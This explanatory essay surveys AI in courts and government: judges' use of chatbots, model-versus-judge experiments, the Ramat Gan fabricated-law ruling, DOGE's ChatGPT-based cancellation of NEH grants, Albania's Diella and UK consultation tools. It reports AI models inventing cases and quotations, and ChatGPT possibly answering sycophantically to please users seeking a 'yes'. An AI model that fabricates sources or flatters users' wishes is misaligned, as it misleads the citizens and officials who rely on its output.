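Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply than others, or less likely. The share of judges who use AI could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the 390 judges who did not reply use it, to 91 per cent, if all of them do. Fifteen judges also named tools they used and then said they did not use AI in their work.

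Judges may know even less about how their staff use AI. One judge reported that a clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI program to write one. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake. That memo did no harm, but Lawfare reports that staff of two federal judges used AI to draft orders containing fabrications. One of those orders attributed invented quotations to the defendants. About a quarter of the judges in the survey had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and 46 per cent said court administrators had offered them no training.

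The judges preferred research tools built for lawyers to general chatbots. These tools can search a database of real cases, which makes invented ones less likely, but they can still misstate what a real case decided. According to *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, English guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts and for administration but warns judges against using it for legal research or analysis. Legal research is the most common use of AI among American judges.

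Even a summary that recommends nothing can influence a defendant's sentence, for example by leaving out the page of a 400-page file on which a doctor describes the defendant's illness. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice* reports a lecture in which Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, said that judicial independence requires "freedom from hidden dependencies that shape the answer". She fears that standard prompts and summaries could slowly lead to standard outcomes.

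### Giving a model and a judge the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment previously run with 31 American federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in a war crimes case. In its four versions, the defendant is either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it. If only the law matters, decisions should change with the precedent and not with the defendant's character.

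Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not, whereas the judges showed the reverse pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. The result for the judges is less certain than the model's, because only about eight judges saw each version of the case, while researchers can repeat the test on the model as often as they like.

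Eric Posner described a second comparison in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. In a complicated case about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the comparison to three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and to six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They used short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness, and compared the models with laypeople, lawyers and judges. People balanced the two, but models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, and models told to do justice disregarded the law. Asking for reasons or supplying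 precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers told them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own.

Newer models seem to be less extreme. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them. Each model received the evidence, the statutes that might apply and comparable precedents, but not the outcome. Lawyers had prepared three judgments for every case: the court's own decision, one that applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and one that relied on grounds that the law or evidence did not support. The researchers recorded which judgment was closest to the model's decision in type of outcome and length of sentence. They compared lengths on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between one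 year and two counts for more than the difference between ten and 11.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid rule-following | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

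The four commercial models at the top departed from the court's decisions 53 times in total, and 39 of those departures were too rigid. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more often invented grounds. A court that runs its own model to keep files confidential may therefore face a different kind of error from one that buys a commercial service.

The commercial models' scores may overstate their ability. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the recorded sentence in 85 per cent of cases, and two human judges would be unlikely to agree that often. The researchers changed the names of those involved, but the recordings were public, so the models may have learned about some of the cases in training. The test also treats the court's decision as the right one.

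Matching the outcome does not show that a model reasoned well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), several models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average, they got the facts right 72 per cent of the time, but the legal reasoning right less than 40 per cent of the time. One examiner commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When the researchers had another language model mark the answers, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners', so a court can't safely use a second model to check the first. These models were older than those in *JusticeAxis*, and examiners would need to read the newer models' judgments to find out whether their reasoning has improved as much as their outcomes.

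All these experiments compare judges alone with models alone. A judge who reads a model's draft might correct its rigidity, or might adopt it to save time, and these results don't show which is more likely.

### Is strict rule-following a strength?

Posner and Saran's result could mean that the judges let an irrelevant fact sway them and the model did the job better, or that the judges understood something about justice that the model missed. Posner and Saran note that the model resembled students, whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges.

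*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) defends applying the law strictly. Kieffaber imagines a country founded in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run language model applies them. Citizens could ask the model whether something they planned to do was lawful. He argues that textualists, who believe judges should apply the words of a law as written, must welcome such a system to be consistent. He adds that it would protect unpopular defendants, because judges can feel dislike as well as sympathy.

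The usual reply is that legislators can't foresee every case. Suppose a law gives tenants 14 days to contest an eviction, and a tenant files on day 15 after a stay in hospital. If the law allows no exceptions, a textualist will reject her claim, and someone who thinks judges should soften harsh rules will accept it. Neither side can settle that dispute by pointing to the model's accuracy.

But many laws give judges discretion. If this one let a judge extend the deadline "for good reason", a model that applied the deadline without considering whether there was a good reason to extend it would be misapplying the law even by a textualist's standard. Strictness is therefore easiest to defend in cases like the war crimes appeal, where the defendant's character was legally irrelevant, and hardest in sentencing, where the law usually requires judges to weigh the circumstances.

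Katz and Zamir also found that the same model became a strict judge or a lawless one depending on its instructions, so whoever writes those instructions would be choosing a philosophy of law for every case the model decides. Human judges have such philosophies too, but each judge has her own, and the parties can learn about it from her past judgments.

Uniformity carries a similar risk. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared how people and models judge what is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give. The typical answers were often similar, but the models' answers clustered far more tightly than people's. Consistent treatment is fair if the shared answer is right. Suppose 1,000 tenants bring the same claim. If judges decide 850 of the cases correctly, the 150 mistakes will stand out, and lawyers can cite the better decisions on appeal. If one model decides every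 case, it will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. If it gets them wrong, there will be few or no correct decisions to reveal the mistake.

Posner himself is sceptical of AI judges. He points out that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and may leave out what really moved the judge. A model's stated reasons may also fail to explain its decision. By Posner's own account, this objection applies to human judges too, so it supports caution about both.

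### The Ramat Gan ruling

In March 2026 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on the consequences of a public body citing invented law. The municipality of Ramat Gan had refused a parent's request for transport for a child with special needs, citing an Education Ministry directive and several court judgments. NEWSru.co.il's *Верховный суд запретил государству делегировать ИИ принятие решений по обращениям граждан* reports that neither the directive nor the judgments existed.

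The parent went to court, and the municipality's filings contained more invented sources. After the parent pointed this out, the municipality's next filing quoted a position that the Supreme Court had never taken. The court ordered the municipality to pay the parent 30,000 shekels. It held that this was more than a technical slip, because earlier rulings had already set out the duty the municipality broke.

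Justice Noam Sohlberg explained why invented law is especially dangerous when it appears in a letter to a citizen. In court, an opponent and a judge can look up each source. But most people who receive a refusal full of legal references cannot check them, so they accept it without suspicion, and a court will probably never see the case. If 100 families were refused transport in this way and five sued, the court could correct those five decisions, but the other 95 children would still have no transport.

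Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz added that an authority that leaves a decision to an AI system may in some cases be unlawfully giving up its own power. When a legislature gives a municipality the power to decide who gets transport, it expects the municipality to consider each child. If officials only pass on what a program produced, nobody with legal authority has considered the child, and the decision may be invalid. According to the article's headline, the court has banned the state from delegating such decisions to AI, but her point, as reported, concerned only certain cases.

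She also rejected the easiest defence, that an official had signed the letter. In her view, formal human oversight does not solve the problem, and people must take part from the design and training of the system onwards and competently check the substance of its output. The municipality's conduct shows why, because it employed people who could have looked up the directive but went on inventing sources after the parent had told it what was wrong.

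As a partial remedy, an authority could link to the full text of every rule and judgment it cites, and software could block any letter whose links lead nowhere. This would catch sources that don't exist, but a competent person would still have to read the sources to check that the letter describes them correctly.

### What the rules require

England and Wales have since adopted a rule that relies heavily on human checking. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, calls its approach "cautious but positive" and allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the further requirement that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning. The judge must review,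 verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. A central steering group controls which tools the courts develop, test and adopt.

The steering group could meet Canfy-Steinitz's demand for involvement at the design stage. The duty to approve every output is weaker protection if Vos is right that overloaded judges will approve whatever a machine gives them. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, offered a better test when he described using ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He gave it a task he was about to do himself and already knew what a correct answer would look like. A judge who asks a language model about an unfamiliar area of law fails that test, even if she is conscientious about approving the result.

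Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, would set different limits on AI for different tasks. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he considers the case for AI strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses the material or proposes an outcome, and weakest when it writes the judge's reasons. This is more precise than a general ban on replacing judges, but the categories overlap, because gathering information involves choosing what to leave out.

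The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes a system as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. It exempts purely administrative aids. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible before a court starts using the product. The Act therefore governs how a system is designed, which a judge's signature can't do. However, the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, and judges are already using language models. In the meantime, courts can consult two sets of non-binding guidelines issued in December 2025. One is from UNESCO, and the other, which Prince mentions in *AI and the evolving risks to justice*, is from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body.

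### What judicial immunity leaves open

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips sued a Nevada state judge, claiming that the judge had handed the whole decision in Phillips's case to AI. As Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains, American judges are immune from claims for damages even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The exceptions are acts that are not judicial in character and acts entirely outside the judge's jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because a ruling made without human judgment is not a judge's ruling.

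Federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether judges normally do it, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the judge acted in an official capacity. Issuing a decision in a pending case clearly qualifies. The test concerns the kind of act rather than how the judge performed it.

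Navarro protects judges from paying damages but does not give them permission to delegate to AI, because it did not decide whether the judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it. Immunity has a good purpose, because almost every case has a loser, and judges who feared being sued by losers might decide timidly. Litigants can still appeal or complain to a disciplinary body.

Those remedies work poorly against hidden delegation. An appeal court can see that a judgment cites a fake case, but a judgment that a model wrote without obvious errors looks like any other. If the judge kept no record of what she asked the model, Phillips's claim would be almost impossible to prove, even in a forum that could hear it. For the same reason, the word "accountable" in the English statement means less than it seems to. Courts could make judges more accountable by requiring them to keep their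 prompts and the model's answers, and to disclose them to an appeal court on request.

### A right to a human judge

Menon argues that AI cannot bear judicial responsibility or replace the human encounter in a fair hearing. Someone who loses her home has reason to want another person to have listened to her and to answer for the result. Posner makes a related argument about close cases where either result would be defensible: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A machine might choose equally well, but the public can criticise a judge for a choice the judge could have made differently.

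The argument is strongest for people who will get a hearing, and many wait a long time for one. bzh.life's *Королівський суд Британії почав розглядати справи за допомогою штучного інтелекту* reports that England and Wales had more than 80,000 outstanding criminal cases at the start of 2026, over twice as many as before the pandemic. AI can reduce such delays without deciding anything, so a right to a human judge does not rule out using it this way. The same article describes tests of tools that transcribe conversations with offenders and help judges find cases that are ready for trial.

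AI is also changing what people can do without a lawyer. According to Prince, Vos said that almost every individual without a lawyer, and every small business, now uses AI, turning first to ChatGPT or Copilot. The Lady Chief Justice, Sue Carr, says many judges find AI-assisted documents from such people more useful and easier to follow than unassisted ones, as sud.ua's *У Великій Британії судді дедалі частіше віддають перевагу документам* reports. This narrows the gap between people with and without lawyers in presenting a case, but those without lawyers are still less able to spot errors. Prince warns that chatbots invent cases and encourage users with overconfident answers. A company's lawyers will find an invented case in a tenant's claim, but the tenant may not notice a false argument in the company's defence.

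Courts might be able to rule faster and still respect the right if the parties consent to a ruling by AI. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, writes that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his traffic ticket, and suggests that courts try such rulings in minor cases if all parties agree. His choice was easy because little was at stake. A tenant who needs her deposit back to rent another flat doesn't have much of a choice if she can get a machine's ruling tomorrow or a judge's in a year. Consent needs particular care in private arbitration, because companies often put agreement to arbitrate in terms and conditions that customers don't read. Posner expects AI use to grow in arbitration before it does in the courts, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform.

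A court could also let a model rule first and guarantee a new hearing before a human judge to anyone who asks for one. Suppose a court receives 1,000 small claims a year and has one judge, who can hear 250. Without AI, the queue grows by 750 every year. If a model decides each claim within a week and the losing parties in 200 cases ask for a new hearing, the judge can hear all 200.

Under this scheme, people who can't tell that a ruling is wrong won't ask for a new hearing, which is the weakness Sohlberg identified in Ramat Gan. The judge in this example still has time for 50 more cases, which the court could choose at random from the 800 that nobody challenged. If she found five wrongly decided, there would probably be about 80 such mistakes among the 800. The court would then have good reason to reopen the rest, or to stop using the model.

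## Delegated government decisions: US humanities grants and Albania's virtual minister

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds books, archives, museum exhibits and documentaries. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January, used ChatGPT to find reasons for many of the cancellations. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, whose name was on the cancellation letters, didn't know that anyone had used a language model.

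Grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### From description to cancellation

Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff therefore reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related topics as high, medium, low or not applicable. They passed the list to the two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who were in their twenties and had no experience in grant-making or the humanities.

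Fox then looked for reasons to cancel grants that the NEH's staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no, include an explanation, and be under 120 characters. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

One of the descriptions was for *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. ChatGPT classified the film as DEI because it "addresses gender-based violence and overlooked histories" and amplifies marginalised voices. Fox copied such answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to McDonald. Fox later testified that the label was correct, because the film was about "marginalized female voices during the Holocaust". McDonald testified that he had never asked for the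 grant to be cancelled, but DOGE cancelled it.

The standard letter told grantees that their work no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the grant's terms, although nobody had checked whether individual grantees had broken any. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. Fox sent the letters from outside the NEH's email system, and DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature. A filmmaker who received one could not tell from it why she had lost her grant, so she had little chance of contesting the decision.

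Many of ChatGPT's other answers were absurd. It classified a whaling museum's new pavilion as DEI because the museum wanted an "inclusive" experience for visitors. It also classified an edition of ancient Roman laws as DEI because the edition would contribute to understanding Roman history. It summarised a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, then added "#DEI".

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT was being sycophantic, having inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted a yes. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. A careful person asked whether an "inclusive" exhibit relates "at all" to inclusion might also say yes. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by running the same descriptions again, first with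 a definition of DEI and then asking whether each project is unrelated to it.

McDonald noticed the problem. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant where the rationale showed no DEI component. But he added that the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald should have been in charge, but he had no power to act on his objection. Automation bias does not explain this failure, because he had read the machine's output and seen that some of it made no sense.

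ChatGPT probably had less effect on which grants survived than some accounts suggest. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that its outputs were the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants, but McMahon puts the number cancelled because of a DEI label at 1,057. DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so about 97 per cent were removed, with little selection among them. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate", so most of these projects would probably have lost their money even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT did give DOGE a written reason for cancelling each of a large number of grants, within three weeks of Fox's first meeting with the agency's leaders.

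### The judgment

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants pay for what scholars and artists want to say. Officials therefore can't withdraw a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they think it expresses.

She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Ascher explains that DOGE cancelled grants because their descriptions referred to a particular race or sex. ChatGPT flagged one book, for example, because it "explores a Black-led project".

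Finally, DOGE had no legal power over the grants. Congress gave the power to award them to the NEH's chair, who normally has to wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens before deciding on an application. DOGE also treated a focus on minority cultures or under-represented scholars as a fault, although Congress had told the NEH to support work on those cultures and pay particular attention to those scholars.

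The government argued that ChatGPT had only supplied context for decisions that people made. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files invented cases and blames the chatbot.

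A more accurate model would not have made the cancellations lawful. McMahon held that the labels' coherence didn't matter, because DOGE was using them to single out ideas it disfavoured. A perfect classifier would not have flagged the project on Roman laws, but it might still have flagged *My Underground Mother*, helping DOGE pursue an unconstitutional purpose more efficiently.

Ascher concludes that language models are tools, and that agencies should use them only where accountable officials can properly check the results. He also notes that the exchanges with ChatGPT recorded the government's motives with a frankness extremely rare in constitutional cases. But those exchanges came to light only because the grantees sued. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and handed over about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

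McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, as the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports. To get a court to order payment, grantees may still have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. The government had argued that the whole case belonged there, citing two emergency orders that the Supreme Court issued in other grant disputes in 2025. A higher court could therefore reject McMahon's conclusion about jurisdiction without rejecting what she said about ChatGPT.

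Even a complete victory comes late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, says the NEH required her to take a year's leave to receive her $60,000 grant. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before her leave was due to begin.

### A minister without a tested system

Albania's government announced that an AI system would clean up public contracts before showing that the system could do it. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, as a member of his new cabinet. Its digital avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian dress. DW reports that Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025), the National Agency for Information Society developed it with Microsoft.

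Reports differed on what Diella would decide. The Tirana Times (2025) described its job as overseeing all public procurement contracts. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) predicted that it would assess every bid independently, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding tenders would pass "step-by-step" from the ministries to the AI, and that the government had not disclosed how far people would oversee it. Awarding contracts would make Diella a decider, not just an adviser that checks officials' work.

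Diella's legal position was also unclear. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Voters therefore know whom to blame, but the head of the government is in charge of a system that is supposed to stop his own ministries from favouring their friends.

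There were reasons to doubt that Rama's announcement would lead to much. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* noted that he had also announced a TikTok ban, yet Albanians could still easily use the app. In October he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for his party's MPs.

A year after the appointment, it was still unclear what part Diella played in tenders, if any. In autumn 2026 the government was still announcing plans for procurement. Prosecutors had opened a criminal inquiry into the agency that built Diella, although there was no evidence that anyone had misused the system. The actress Anila Bisha had also sued over the use of her face. She told DW that she had agreed to let the portal's chatbot use her image and voice for a year, but that nobody had told her they would be used for a minister.

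Even a working version would address only part of the problem, because although nobody can bribe a program, people write the requirements it applies. An official who wants his cousin's firm to win a hospital's laundry contract could require bidders to have run a laundry in the town for ten years, when only that firm has done so. The program would then impartially score the one valid bid. To catch the fraud, it would have to check the requirements as well as the bids, and alert somebody outside the ministry when the requirements exclude nearly everyone. The NEH's grantees faced a similar problem, because the wording of Fox's question did much to determine the answers.

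DOGE had a working model but no carefully planned procedure for using it. Albania announced its virtual minister's mandate before showing a system that could carry it out. A trial on past cases would have helped in both countries. NEH staff could have compared ChatGPT's labels with their own ratings for 50 grants and found the errors in an afternoon. Albania could run a program on several hundred past tenders and check whether it flags the ones where auditors found fraud.

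### Legitimacy when the results are good

Even if Albania built a program that chose the best bid every time, the program might still lack legitimacy, according to John Danaher's argument in *The threat of algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" means rule by algorithm, and Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund denies that people should rule just because they can reliably tell which public decisions are better, since knowing more than others does not by itself give anyone authority over them.

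Danaher extends the argument about experts to algorithms. Public decisions bind people whether or not they agree, so people should be able to take part in making them and to understand how they are made. An algorithm may find patterns in the data that no human can follow, and the more a government relies on it, the less people can take part in public decisions or understand them. Publishing the software would end the secrecy, but a losing bidder might read every line of the program and still not know why it ranked her second.

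Danaher considers whether governments could resist algorithms by keeping them out of such decisions, or accommodate them by finding ways for people to keep up with the machines and continue to take part. He thinks neither approach is likely to succeed without putting at risk other things we value about public decisions.

One can reply that the real alternative is often worse. The Tirana Times reported Rama's promise that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. A firm that loses to a briber can't take part in the decision or understand it either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials steer 20 of every 100 contracts to their friends, while a program picks the wrong bidder in eight and nobody can explain why. The program wrongs fewer firms, and the 20 that lost to the officials' friends never received an honest explanation either. It would be unfair to reject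 the program because an ideal official would do better, when Albania doesn't have such officials.

This is a good reply, but it leaves out what can happen after a bad decision. A court can convict an official who takes a bribe, and a new government can replace him, because he broke the rules. If an opaque program picks the wrong bidder while following its rules, people may not be able to tell that anything went wrong. The reply also depends on the machine taking power away from arbitrary officials, but at the NEH, AI helped two officials act arbitrarily, and faster than they could have alone. The case for handing decisions to a machine is strongest where officials are most corrupt, but the people who would control the machine there are also the least trustworthy.

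*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges Danaher on different grounds. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of what decision-makers owe the public. It adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the way that human rulers do. On this view, whether an unexplained ranking wrongs a losing bidder depends on what she is owed. If she is entitled to reasons and an appeal, it wrongs her even if the winner deserved to win.

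McMahon's judgment suggests that officials who use an algorithm owe an explanation to the person affected by the decision. The algorithm itself may have no duties to the public, but the officials do, and McMahon refused to treat ChatGPT and the government as separate actors. This makes Danaher's problem more manageable where officials keep the power to decide and can explain their decisions in their own words. It does not help where the program is useful because it finds things that officials can't explain.

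### Sorting the public's views

Danaher's concern about participation applies to public consultations, in which a government asks people to comment on its plans. The British government runs about 600 a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team of technical specialists, built a tool called Consult to help analyse the responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

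The task resembled Fox's, in that a language model read short texts and labelled them, but the procedure was much more careful. Consult first generated a draft list of themes for each question, which officials working on the policy could edit. It then assigned themes to each response. Six reviewers divided the responses among themselves, checked the labels and corrected any they thought wrong.

Makinson and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single response, it is twice the number of themes that Consult and the reviewer both assigned, divided by the number Consult assigned plus the number the reviewer assigned. If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Consult averaged 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged in 60 per cent of responses.

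People don't agree perfectly about themes either. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62 per cent of the time. Consult later scored 0.79 and 0.82 on responses to the Independent Water Commission, where human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

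The Scottish figures may overstate how well Consult performed, because the reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each response and may have accepted doubtful labels. The score therefore measures how often people corrected Consult, not how often they would have chosen the same labels independently. A stricter test would hide Consult's labels from the reviewers. The team that built Consult also evaluated it, although it published the tool's failures as well as its successes.

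Makinson and colleagues call the rankings of themes before and after correction "near-identical", and themes did move only about one place on average. But on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. The most common theme also changed on one question. Consult found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277, but after correction A had 250 and B had 329. A minister who asked for the public's main point on that question would have got a different answer before correction than after.

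Consult was worst at identifying reasons that were not on its list of themes. Reviewers used the label "other" 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "other", they also removed Consult's label "no reason given", so the tool had apparently recorded an unexpected reason as no reason. Reviewers caused some of the gap themselves by using "other" by mistake or to mark negative comments. They later said that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced and then shortened, so keeping more of that list might solve much of the problem.

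Unexpected reasons matter in a consultation because a point can be useful even if only one person makes it. A nurse may be the only person to report that one brand of filler keeps causing infections, and hers may be the most useful response of all. Counting themes can hide her comment, even when people do the counting. A tired official on his 900th response might miss it too, but an official who reads everything at least has a chance of noticing it.

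That chance will shrink if officials stop reading every response, as the UK government plans for some major consultations, though they will still review the themes and be able to search the responses. The financial case is strong. The UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that analysing consultation responses costs £20 million a year, and initial tests suggested that Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. Some of that saving could pay for officials to read every response that the tool marks "no reason given", a label it applied 1,086 times in the Scottish consultation. This would have recovered only about a third of the responses that reviewers moved to "other", so officials would also need to read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many they were missing.

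## The Habermas Machine: AI as mediator in public deliberation

Britain's Consult tool sorts comments from people who never respond to one another. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents discuss a public question, let people deliberate together, but they are slow and expensive, and some participants have more influence than others. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator as a way round these problems. The team, most of whom worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called the system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

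The machine resembles a human mediator who meets each side in a separate room and then proposes something they might all accept. Participants write to the machine and never talk to each other.

### How the machine writes a group statement

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion with reasons, and these opinions average 65 words. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft.

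The machine usually does this several times, so the group has several statements to choose from. Participants rank them, and the same voting rule determines the winner. Each person then privately writes a criticism of the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements from the criticisms, the original opinions and the first winner, and the group ranks these too. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The experiments stopped after one round of criticism, but the cycle could continue.

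Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, with extra training on data from 2,473 people. The predicting model scores each draft for each person. If two drafts score *r* and *s*, the estimated probability that the person prefers the first is e^*r* ÷ (e^*r* + e^*s*). A one-point lead therefore means a probability of 73 per cent, and a two-point lead 88 per cent.

Suppose five residents discuss whether to close their high street to cars, and the machine has three drafts. The table shows invented scores.

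| | Close it every day | Close it at weekends | Keep it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Dev | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ella | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The voting rule compares the drafts two at a time, using only the order of each person's scores. Weekend closure beats daily closure by three votes to two, because Cara, Dev and Ella prefer it. It also beats keeping the street open by three to two, with the votes of Ana, Ben and Cara. It therefore wins, although only one person ranks it first.

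Sometimes no draft beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The rule, called the Schulze method, then compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all the drafts.

In this example, the result depends on Cara. The model assigns only a 73 per cent probability to her preferring weekend closure to an open street. If she prefers the open street, a majority prefers that draft to each of the other two, and it should have won. A wrong prediction about one person can therefore change what the group reads. The group's vote offers only some protection, because it excludes any draft the machine has discarded.

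Participants can also correct the machine by criticizing its statements. If Ella has difficulty walking, she might object that the winning statement doesn't explain how she would reach the chemist on a Saturday. The machine could then revise the statement to include access for disabled drivers.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

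The margin is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. This experiment also left out the criticism stage, so it compared only first drafts. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Speed was a clearer advantage, since the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

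A group of 155 people who had not taken part rated the statements. They rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less coloured by the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues say in their summary of these ratings that the machine's statements were also seen as fairer. But the ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

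The evidence for the criticism stage is stronger. Among 1,692 people in 349 groups, between 64 and 68 per cent of final choices favoured the revised statement. To test whether people just liked a statement more after working on it, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank two sets of new statements, only one of which drew on their criticisms. The groups still preferred that set.

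### Agreement and minority views

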